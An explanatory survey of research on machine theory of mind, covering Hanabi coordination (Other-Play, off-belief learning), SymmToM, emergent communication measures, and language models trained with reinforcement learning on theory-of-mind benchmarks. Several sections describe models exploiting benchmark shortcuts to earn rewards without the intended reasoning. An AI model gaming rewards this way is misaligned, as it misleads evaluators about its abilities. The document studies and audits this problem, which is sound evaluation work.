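This removes the need for theory of mind entirely, at least in self-play. The players apply a fixed formula to the cards they see and never need to consider why anyone gave a hint. People designed the formula, and a network might not discover it, but it shows that a near-perfect score is not evidence of theory of mind.

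Bard and colleagues then paired agents from separate training runs. The agents they chose scored at least 20 with copies of themselves but far less with one another, and some pairs scored almost nothing, because their codes were incompatible. For example, one ACHA agent used colour hints to tell its partner to discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

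### Other-Play

*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and always scores 1. A new partner has probably settled on a different one, so the expected score with that partner is only 1/9, or about 0.11. The strangers do better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out without having met.

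The colours in Hanabi are like the nine equal levers, because swapping red and blue throughout the game changes nothing. If *J*(π¹, π²) is the average score of two players who follow the policies π¹ and π², self-play looks for the pair with the highest *J*(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

average over *φ* of *J*(π¹, *φ*(π²))

where *φ* is one of the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. In practice, each agent sees its own random rearrangement in every training game. If one agent says "red" to mean "discard your first card", its partner may perceive the hint as "blue", so the code earns nothing. A rule such as "a hint points out a playable card" still works, because it treats all colours alike.

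Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing method called SAD. They gave some agents the extra task of predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, discardable or neither for certain. They trained twelve agents of each type, using four network designs with three random starting points each.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
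| SAD with the card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. The card-prediction task helped more than Other-Play, even though it concerns only the agent's own cards. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to rely on literal information. Other-Play also leaves some codes intact. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are swapped.

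The benefit of Other-Play varies between studies. The Other-Play agents in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) scored 23.97 in self-play but only 6.26 in cross-play.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the other, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. (In these games, teams kept their points when they ran out of lives.)

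### Off-belief learning

Codes can arise in self-play because the meaning of a hint and the response to it develop together. If Anna starts to say "red" when Ben's first card is useless, Ben gains by discarding that card, and Anna then gains by saying "red" more consistently. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, break this loop by fixing the meaning of past actions in advance. The agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a policy π₀ had produced it, but expects everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from now on. Its estimate of the final score is

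*V*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *h*, π₀) × *V*(*s*, π₁)

Here *h* is what the agent has observed and *s* is a possible true course of the game, including the agent's own cards. The first factor is the probability of *s* if all earlier actions came from π₀. The second is the expected score from *s* if all players follow π₁. Self-play would use π₁ in both places.

In the simplest case, π₀ acts at random. A random hinter has no reason for choosing a particular hint, so the agent adopts the literal reading and gives Ben's red card a 30% chance of being playable. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. Hu and colleagues call this agent level 1. To train a level 2 agent, they repeat the procedure with level 1 as π₀. The level 2 agent assumes that earlier hints came from someone trying to be useful, so it adopts something like Ben's second reading.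 If its partner avoids a move that looks good, the level 2 agent infers that the partner knows something that makes the move bad.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to a single π₁ when the setting that controls the policy's randomness is fixed. In principle, agents trained separately therefore end up with the same policy and have no trouble playing together.

The level 1 agent scored 20.92 in self-play. A team can thus get 84% of a perfect score without inferring anything from one another's choices, so such inferences could add at most about four points. They do seem to help, since level 2 and higher agents cooperated better than level 1 with several unfamiliar partners, including a program that imitates human players.

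### What the score gap can show

Researchers usually summarise these results as the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. For SAD the gap is 23.97 − 2.52 = 21.45 points, and with both additions it is 1.99.

A large gap shows that agents rely on private conventions, but they may still be able to infer what a partner means. Two people without a common language would also fail if they had to cooperate immediately. Bard and colleagues recommended letting an agent watch ten games among its new teammates before joining them, so it has a chance to work out their conventions. The agents they tested had no way to use such games, so their low scores are little evidence of how well an agent could learn a stranger's conventions.

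A small gap is no better as evidence of theory of mind, because agents that learned the same strategy can cooperate well without understanding each other. Level 1 off-belief agents should have almost no gap, yet they draw no conclusions from their partners' choices. Rainbow agents from separate runs learned nearly identical strategies, perhaps because they remember only the last action, so they would probably cooperate well too. The self-play agent that averaged 9.15 with people scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

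In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) describe arbitrary conventions as the typical result of standard training methods. They asked whether cross-play between copies of one program is a fair substitute for cross-play between programs written by different people. They used Yokai, a newer game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They created 22 versions of Other-Play with different technical details, trained each eight times, and kept the 11 versions that played well enough with their usual partners. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

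This makes the usual test more credible for Other-Play, but all the partners still learned by the same basic method. Wolski and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Johannes Forkel and others that cross-play scores can depend on how strongly training encourages varied actions. A researcher could therefore narrow the gap by adjusting that setting, without adding any ability to reason about partners.

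### An agent with explicit beliefs

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) gave a Rainbow agent beliefs directly. One set of numbers contains the probability of each possible card in the agent's own hand. For example, if the agent knows a card is red and all the red 1s and 2s are gone, the remaining cards are two 3s, two 4s and a 5, so the probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%. A second set estimates what the partner believes about the partner's own hand. This is harder to compute because the partner can see the agent's cards and the agent can't, so the agent assumes it holds its most probable hand.

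Fuchs and colleagues also added a reward for informative hints. The agent can see its partner's real cards, so it can measure the distance *D* between those cards and what the partner probably believes. The bonus for a hint is

*D*(before the hint) − *D*(after the hint)

which is positive if the hint brings the partner's belief closer to the truth. The table shows average self-play scores.

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
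|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| With beliefs about its own cards | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
| With beliefs about partners' beliefs as well | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

Beliefs about partners' beliefs clearly helped only with four players. Fuchs and colleagues also report that these beliefs improved on Rainbow only when combined with the bonus, so part of the gain may come simply from rewarding the agent for giving informative hints. Both sets of beliefs use only the literal content of hints, so they represent what a partner has been told and can see, but not the purpose of a partner's hint. Fuchs and colleagues did not test the agents with new partners.

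### SymmToM and the true-belief oracle

When a Hanabi agent scores badly, it may have misjudged what its partner knew, or judged this correctly and still chosen badly. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces SymmToM, an environment where researchers can compare ordinary agents with an *oracle*, an agent that receives accurate information about what everyone knows.

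Three or four agents move around a grid, and each starts with some pieces of information. At every step, an agent can move one square and say one piece it knows. Agents see the whole grid but hear only their immediate neighbours. An agent earns a point for each new piece it hears and a point for each listener to whom its message is new. Once it knows every piece, it can visit its own recharge base for a large reward (12 points with three agents and six pieces), but it then forgets everything it learned from others.

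An agent must therefore keep track of what the others know. Suppose Red sees Blue and Green next to each other but is too far away to hear them. If Blue told Green about piece 1, Red will earn nothing by telling Green too. If Green later uses its recharge base, that message may become valuable again.

Sclar and colleagues built several agents that maintain a table of who knows what. The researchers wrote most of the rules for updating the table, and the versions differ in how they treat conversations the agent can't hear. The "conservative" agent assumes nobody said anything. The "greedy" agent assumes each speaker shared the piece of information that the fewest listeners knew. A third learns to estimate the probability of each message. For comparison, the researchers trained one agent without memory and one with a general-purpose memory. They also wrote a simple program in which agents meet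 in the centre of the grid, share all the pieces they know in turn, visit their bases once they know everything, and return to the centre.

The table shows the average reward per agent in three of the twelve settings, and Sclar and colleagues' results averaged over all twelve.

| Agent | 3 agents, 3 pieces, small grid | 4 agents, 4 pieces, small grid | 3 agents, 6 pieces, large grid | All twelve settings |
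|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40 | 34 | 33 | 22.6 |
| General-purpose memory | 39 | 30 | 24 | 24.4 |
| Conservative | 36 | 40 | 55 | 31.7 |
| Greedy | 37 | 34 | 61 | 32.7 |
| Learned probabilities | 41 | 36 | 24 | 23.2 |
| Oracle | 42 | 70 | 40 | 44.8 |
| Simple program | 39 | 60 | 58 | 64.0 |

The oracle is a useful comparison because it learns in the same way as the other learned agents and differs mainly in the information it receives. With four agents and four pieces, it earns 70 points and the best of the other learned agents earns 40, so correct information about others' knowledge appears to add about 30 points. In the first setting, an agent with no memory does almost as well as the oracle. Tracking others' knowledge hardly matters there, so a good score would not be evidence that an agent does it.

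The oracle also knows about some conversations that no observer could have reconstructed, so even an ideal reasoner might not match its performance. That performance is not an upper bound either, because the oracle still has to learn how to use the information it receives. On the large grid with six pieces, the greedy agent beat the oracle by 21 points, although the results varied widely between training runs.

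The simple program is a bigger problem for the claim that SymmToM requires theory of mind. It keeps track of its own knowledge but not of anyone else's, and it beat the oracle in nine of the twelve settings. A better policy that tracks others' knowledge may well exist, since the program repeats pieces that everyone has heard. But an agent following a fixed routine could earn more on average than any of the learned agents did.

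Sclar and colleagues also designed small tests for particular levels of reasoning. In one test of beliefs about beliefs, the agent had to predict where another agent would go and meet it there. The oracle passed 76% of trials and the agent without memory passed 74%. The researchers suggest the other agent's movement gave useful feedback. If so, the tested agent could have followed the other agent without considering what that agent believed about anyone.

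### Messages that no listener uses

In SymmToM, the researchers decide what each message means. In other experiments, agents start with meaningless symbols and may develop their own language. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that these symbols can correlate with what the agents do even when the agents are not informing one another. They distinguish *positive signaling*, where messages depend on what the speaker observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the listener does.

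Their agents played short games in which two players exchange messages and then act at the same time. A table of payoffs, which both can see, determines their rewards and changes at random every round. One common measure of signalling, *speaker consistency*, is the mutual information between a speaker's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

*SC* = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))]

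The measure is zero if the message reveals nothing about the sender's action. With two possible actions, the agents scored 0.202, far above the 0.001 for random messages, so they seemed to be announcing their plans.

Lowe and colleagues then trained agents while replacing each message with a random symbol before it arrived. Speaker consistency was 0.198, and the agents earned just as much reward. The messages correlated with the actions because the network computed both from the same hidden layer. That layer has to separate situations by which action is best, and the message output picks up some of this separation, much as a linear probe would. Speaker consistency was 0.171 even when they did not train the message output, but it fell to 0.028 when messages and actions came from separate networks.

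The listeners had little reason to use the messages, since a classifier could predict the other player's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message together. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also notes that a receiver can ignore a message no matter how informative it is.

Correlating one agent's messages with the other's actions can miss real listening, so it does not solve the problem. Suppose a speaker chooses A or B with equal probability and always announces its choice truthfully. The listener then chooses X or Y to maximise its own payoff, shown in the middle columns of the table.

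| Game | A and X | A and Y | B and X | B and Y | Listener's choice after "A" | Listener's choice after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | X | Y |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Y | X |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | X | X |

If games 1 and 2 are equally common, the listener chooses X half the time, whether the message is "A" or "B". Averaged over both games, the message and the action are uncorrelated, even though the listener's action depends on the message in each game.

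Lowe and colleagues therefore propose the *causal influence of communication*. The researcher holds the game fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn, and records how the listener's action probabilities change:

*CIC* = Σ *p*(*m*) *p*(*a* | *m*) log [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)]

Here *a* is the listener's action, and *p*(*a*) is its probability averaged over the messages. In game 1, each message makes one action certain, and each action has an average probability of ½. With base-2 logarithms, the result is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. Game 2 also gives 1 bit. In game 3, the listener chooses X whatever it hears, so the result is 0 bits, although the speaker is as truthful as before.

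By this measure, changing the message had almost no effect on the trained listener in 89.3% of games with two actions and four messages, and in 99.9% of games with eight actions. The published values start at the logarithm of the number of messages rather than at zero, so only the amount above that minimum is meaningful. Lowe and colleagues prefer this measure to setting all the messages to zero in a trained agent, because networks can fail on unusual inputs even if the messages carried nothing useful.

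*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", and it is a weak test of theory of mind. If Ben discards his first card whenever Anna says "red", her message strongly affects what he does, but he need not have thought about her. A more informative intervention would keep the hint the same and change what else Anna could have said. Bard and colleagues note that a hint about a red card is especially informative when the hinter passed up another good hint, such as one about a third player's blue 1. If the researcher replaces that blue 1 with a useless card, an agent that considers the hinter's reasons should become less confident that its red card is playable, while an agent that follows a simple code should act as before. As in Standoff, training would have to exclude such pairs of situations.

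## Language models trained with reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tests

The agents in the communication games began with meaningless symbols, so researchers had to infer from behaviour what each message did. A language model can answer questions in English, so researchers can tell it a story and ask what a character believes. Because such questions have definite answers, they can also serve as training tasks for reinforcement learning. Results since 2025 seem to conflict. Some researchers found large gains in very small models, some found no transfer to new tests, and some found solid gains once the training data were free of shortcuts.

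### How a right answer becomes a reward

In this kind of training, the language model is the policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next word or part of a word. The model receives a story and a question and writes several responses, which differ because it picks words partly at random. Each response contains reasoning and then a final answer, marked so that a program can find it. The program compares this answer with the correct one and assigns a reward, and training makes responses that earn higher rewards more likely.

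Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, gave 1 point for the correct format and subtracted 1 for an incorrect one. They added 2 points for a right answer and subtracted 2 for a wrong one. A correctly formatted response therefore earns 3 points if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others to the same question:

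*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all *r*) / (standard deviation of all *r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage. If the model writes eight correctly formatted responses and two are right, the rewards average (3 + 3 − 6)/8 = 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.73. Each right response then has an advantage of 3/1.73 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of everything in the right responses, including their reasoning, and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. If all eight are right, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

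The program does not check the reasoning, so a response that tracks what each character saw earns the same reward as one that guesses from a pattern, provided both reach the right answer. The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which in the studies below trains the model to output the correct answer without writing any reasoning.

### A story that rewards shortcuts

Ann, Ben and Cara are in the kitchen, and the key is in the drawer. Ann leaves. Ben moves the key to the jar and leaves. Cara then moves the key to the box. Everyone in the kitchen sees what happens there, and nobody comes back or talks about the key.

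A model could answer questions about this story by always naming the key's first location, or by naming where the key was when the first character mentioned in the question left.

| Question | Correct answer | First location | Location when the first-named character left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Ann think the key is? | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Where does Ben think the key is? | Jar | Drawer | Jar |
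| Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is? | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Where does Ben think Ann thinks it is? | Drawer | Drawer | Jar |
| Where does Ben think Cara thinks it is? | Jar | Drawer | Jar |

Always naming the first location gives the right answer three times out of five. Answering based on the first-named character's departure works four times out of five, failing only when Ben knows that Ann missed something. Neither rule requires the model to consider what one character believes about another, but a model that learned either one from its rewards would appear to have improved at reasoning about nested beliefs.

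### Large gains, little transfer

Lu and colleagues trained versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The 3,200 training questions came from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Hi-ToM has computer-generated stories like the one above, with five characters and questions that nest up to four beliefs. ExploreToM has stories that a search program selected because they were difficult for language models. The researchers kept questions that nest four beliefs (fourth-order questions) out of training. On these, the smallest model improved from 23.83% to 85.83%, and a 7-billion-parameter version built for long texts improved from 17.83% to 94.50%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 46.17%.

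Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a separate Qwen2.5 model on each combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, which consists of conversations that characters join and leave. They then tested the models on OpenToM, a set of longer stories kept out of training. The table compares their results with those of Lu and colleagues and with later ones from Zhong and colleagues, all for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

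| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | Hi-ToM, fourth order | 28.8% | 82.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM | Hi-ToM, fourth order | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM | FANToM | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Seven combinations | FANToM, answers as lists | 43.0% | 40.9–45.9% |
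| Sarangi and Salam | Seven combinations | OpenToM | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4% | 89.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |

The results of the two 2025 studies are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Both found large gains on tests that resemble the training data. Lu and colleagues also found a gain on ToMi, which was absent from training, but its short generated stories about moved objects are much like Hi-ToM's. Sarangi and Salam used a less similar test and found no clear gain. Even changing the question format removed the benefit, since models that had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about who knew a fact in FANToM were no better at listing everyone who knew it.

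Before training, Sarangi and Salam's model answered 65.8% of first-order Hi-ToM questions correctly and 34.2% of fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3%, 77.5%, 86.7% and 94.2% from first to fourth order, so the highest-order questions had become the easiest. When they trained the model on fourth-order questions alone, its first-order accuracy fell to 35.0%. They concluded that the model had exploited regularities in the generated stories.

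The kitchen story suggests one possible regularity. If nobody returns or talks, the answer to a nested question is the object's location when the first of the named characters left. If that is Ann, she saw no later moves, and the other named characters know this because they saw her leave. With five characters leaving in random order, the first to leave is among the named characters in 20% of first-order questions, 40% of second-order, 60% of third-order and 80% of fourth-order ones. A model that always names the object's location at the first departure is therefore right at least that often. Hi-ToM's stories are more complicated, because characters return and sometimes tell one another things, but the same tendency would make deeper questions easier to guess. It would also explain why practice on fourth-order questions made first-order answers worse.

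Lu and colleagues found a different sign of shortcuts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose responses became 88.4% shorter after training while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. The smallest models often repeated the answer instead of giving their reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning without written reasoning brought the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 88.17% accuracy on fourth-order questions, slightly higher than reinforcement learning did. Models evidently don't need to work through the characters' beliefs in writing to answer these questions.

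The larger models kept writing out who had seen what. When Lu and colleagues gave the long-text model's reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.83%. When they removed the concluding sentence from the reasoning, accuracy rose to only 77.33%. The reasoning therefore contained useful information, although its earlier sentences may sometimes have revealed the answer.

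### Auditing the benchmarks

Researchers have known since before large language models that programs can pass theory-of-mind tests without having theory of mind. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) showed that biases in earlier tests made this possible, and introduced ToMi as a replacement with fewer of these biases. In 2026, Zhong and colleagues examined eight benchmarks and found shortcuts in four, including ToMi.

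Their audit starts with a small sample of questions that covers each type, depth and answer. They show the sample to a language model and ask for rules that might predict the answers. They then turn each rule into a short program and run it on other questions from the same benchmark. A rule counts as a shortcut if it scores at least 20 percentage points more than guessing or always giving the most common answer, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

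| Benchmark | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the first-named character left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room if the question asks for a room, and otherwise the last container | 87% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows a fact if a short extract names that person, and reject any option that says the text "does not provide" the information | 86% of the questions they apply to |
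| ToMi | Name the last container for questions with "really" or "now", and the first for questions about the beginning | 75% |

The Hi-ToM result is the strongest, because the rule reaches 99% on third- and fourth-order questions, which are supposed to be the most demanding. The ToMi result is less convincing because "Where is the apple really?" is a control question about the world, and naming the last container is the correct way to answer it. To show that a rule bypasses beliefs, researchers would need to report its accuracy on belief questions separately.

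The audit also looks for giveaways in the wording, such as correct options that tend to be longer. If *Z* is a feature of an option and *Y* is whether the option is correct, the score is

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

where *I* is the mutual information between the two and *H* is the uncertainty about *Y*. The score is 0 if the feature reveals nothing and 1 if it gives the answer away. With two options, it is 0.53 if the longer one is right 90% of the time. Zhong and colleagues average the scores for several features and flag a benchmark if the average is at least 0.15. One strong giveaway could therefore escape notice. A score of 0.53 averaged with four zeros is only 0.11.

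Four benchmarks passed the audit: OpenToM, the conversation-based ToMATO, and two that combine text with video, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. They include more questions about intentions and attitudes, which are harder to answer by tracking an object. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks may contain undiscovered shortcuts, since the audit can detect only those that a person or model proposes.

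### Training on the benchmarks that passed

On these four benchmarks, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did better than supervised fine-tuning. On OpenToM, it scored 89.1% and supervised fine-tuning scored 83.1%. The difference came from second-order questions, which ask about nested beliefs. Reinforcement learning scored 87.7% on these and supervised fine-tuning 77.3%, while both scored 95.0% on first-order questions. When Zhong and colleagues rewarded right answers but told the model not to write any reasoning, it scored only 78.7% overall.

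When they trained the same model on ExploreToM, the order reversed. The version without written reasoning scored 96.1%, supervised fine-tuning 95.8%, and reinforcement learning with reasoning 94.3%. This largely resolves one disagreement. Lu and colleagues found supervised fine-tuning as good as reinforcement learning because they measured both on benchmarks where a simple rule is enough.

The disagreement about transfer is only partly resolved. A model trained on ExploreToM became worse at Hi-ToM, while one trained on OpenToM improved on both of the other benchmarks that Zhong and colleagues tried. But the larger gain, 9.0 points, was on ExploreToM, which has shortcuts of its own. On ToMATO, which passed the audit, the gain was 2.9 points, compared with 42.7 points on OpenToM itself. Supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM, unlike reinforcement learning, lowered ToMATO accuracy, by 10.7 points.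 When the setting of MMToM changed from the familiar apartment to a medieval castle or a spaceship, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points after reinforcement learning and 7.3 after supervised fine-tuning.

A direct test of the shortcut's effect would be to train the same model on two versions of one benchmark, one with the shortcut and one without. The benchmarks that passed the audit differ from those that failed in many other ways, including topic and length. None of those that passed has questions beyond second order, so the fourth-order gains that Lu and colleagues reported could not be tested on them.

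Zhong and colleagues also tested for shortcuts that their audit had missed. They used GPT-5 to change a few decisive words in each story so that the right answer changed too, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2% after reinforcement learning and from 83.1% to 66.0% after supervised fine-tuning. They summarise the two accuracies, *a* on the original stories and *b* on the rewritten ones, as

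(*a* + *b* − 1) / *a*

The model trained with reinforcement learning must have answered the rewritten version correctly for at least 79% of the stories it got right in their original form, since (0.891 + 0.812 − 1)/0.891 = 0.79. For the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, the minimum is 59%.

The result shows that the model uses the decisive words, but not how it uses them. A rule that linked the word "dislike" to the answer "negative" would pass many of these tests. The model's mistakes are stronger evidence. The researchers inspected them and found that in about half, the model lost track of which character or object the question was about, such as by answering a second-order question as if it were first-order. In about another 15%, the model reasoned correctly but gave the wrong final option.

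In *Learning Perception to Action Rules*, Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to restrict their reasoning to short if–then rules that connect what a character perceives, believes and does. This raised average accuracy by 7.2% over unrestricted reasoning and used fewer words. Supervised training to copy such rules did not reliably help.

### Altered stories and the two meanings of success

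Changing a few words to expose a shortcut is an older idea. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new false-belief tasks that could not have appeared in any model's training data, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as six-year-olds. In one standard task, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent so the character could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate.

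These results are now dated, and larger models have become more sensitive to what characters know. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and others that found this trend across 41 models with public weights. But researchers still disagree about how to interpret such tests. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. A model may give the same answers as people, or it may arrive at them by the same computation. The paper illustrates the difference with a program that looks up every product in a table, which gives the right answers but has not learned to multiply.

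Researchers who report success have mostly shown that a model's answers match people's, while those who alter the test stories are trying to show that its computations differ from people's. Both groups can be right about the same model. Hu and colleagues prefer to study the computations, and they recommend benchmarks such as AGENT, which trains models on one kind of scene and tests them on another.

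Hu and colleagues also warn that results from altered stories can mislead. People do worse on the transparent bag too, though not as badly as the models did. A model may fail because it does not connect transparency with seeing, which is a gap in its knowledge of bags. Long disclaimers can also mislead. If a story mentions that the character cannot smell or taste the contents, a reader may assume the author had a reason to say so and conclude that the character must rely on the label. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend control questions that make the same demands without involving a belief, much like the photograph task that Zaitchik devised as a control for false-belief tests.

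Passing a test can also be misleading. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while she is away, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Companies can also train their models on published failures, so a model may pass the transparent-bag test without any change in how it handles beliefs in general.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

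All of these tests ask a model about characters whose fate does not affect it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such tests measure only *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others do, think or feel. They contrast this with *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a partner. They measure it by regret:

regret = Σ (*r*ₜ* − *r*ₜ)

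Here *r*ₜ* is the reward in round *t* for the best possible response to the partner, and *r*ₜ is the reward the model received.

Language models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays Rock, Paper wins every round. A model that chooses its three moves equally often averages zero, so its regret relative to always playing Paper is 1 per round.

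| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played as if it could not predict them, so it clearly had information that it did not use. Other models had a similar problem even when Riemer and colleagues gave them the partner's next move in the prompt. Llama 3 still had a regret of 0.238, almost three times that of the simple program, which had to learn from experience.

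These models are now old, and the last row of the table already shows a change. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and the smaller Qwen model learned from it. The Qwen model played better than the simple program, although it predicted its partner's moves much less accurately when asked. But its skill was narrow, and its regret against Rock, Paper, Scissors partners whose moves depended on its own was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the program. More recent models do better at a harder version of this task, at least when they can write code. Chirra and colleagues had them write programs for OvercookedV2, and those programs coordinated with unfamiliar partners.

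Riemer and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a game requires adaptation. They take the best response to one partner and measure its regret against another. Paper, the best response to Rock, has a regret of 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors, for an average of 1. In a game where one strategy works best with every partner, the average would be 0, and a good score would not be evidence of adaptation. Two of the Overcooked kitchens came close to this, because agents did as well with strangers as with their usual partners.

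But low regret is not evidence of theory of mind either. The simple program keeps a table of which moves have worked well and does not represent anyone's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves, not by the method used to solve it.

Question-answering tests also leave out the decision of whether to think about someone's beliefs at all and how many levels deep to go, as Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind Your Theory*. In everyday life, people have to decide both before they work out what the beliefs are. With too little depth they may miss a deception, and with too much they may suspect one where there is none. In a benchmark, the question usually determines both whether and how deeply the model must reason about beliefs. When Wagner and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many levels Hi-ToM and FANToM questions required,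 it was almost always right, although it often answered the questions themselves incorrectly.

A useful test would mix stories in which beliefs matter with stories in which they do not, because a model may assume a false belief in almost every story, as GPT-4o seemed to do on GridToM.

### The models of late 2026

The number of levels in a question is also an unreliable guide to how much reasoning it needs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the separate events that a reader must tell apart. In the kitchen story, "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the key is?" has two levels but an *effective order* of one, because the key's initial position settles both what Ann thinks and what she thinks Ben thinks. "Where does Ben think Ann thinks it is?" has an effective order of two, because Ben's own belief depends on his moving the key to the jar, while his belief about what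 Ann thinks depends on the key's initial position. This is also the only question in the table on which the rule about the first-named character's departure fails.

By this measure, only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions are truly second-order, and only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions are truly fourth-order. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a lower-order question. Hi-ToM also contains errors, since 138 of its 600 questions have two different official answers. High scores on Hi-ToM are therefore weak evidence of deep reasoning in both older and newer models.

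You et al. created HopToM, whose main questions all have a full effective order from one to five. In September 2026 they tested four recent models on it, though more capable ones have come out since. The models had to answer in their own words. The table also includes the four models' averages with step-by-step reasoning (on the prose stories only) and with extended thinking, which allows much longer reasoning before an answer. The last row shows results for 20 people.

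| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, direct answer | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, direct answer | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, direct answer | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average, step by step | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
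| Average, extended thinking | – | – | – | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| People | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

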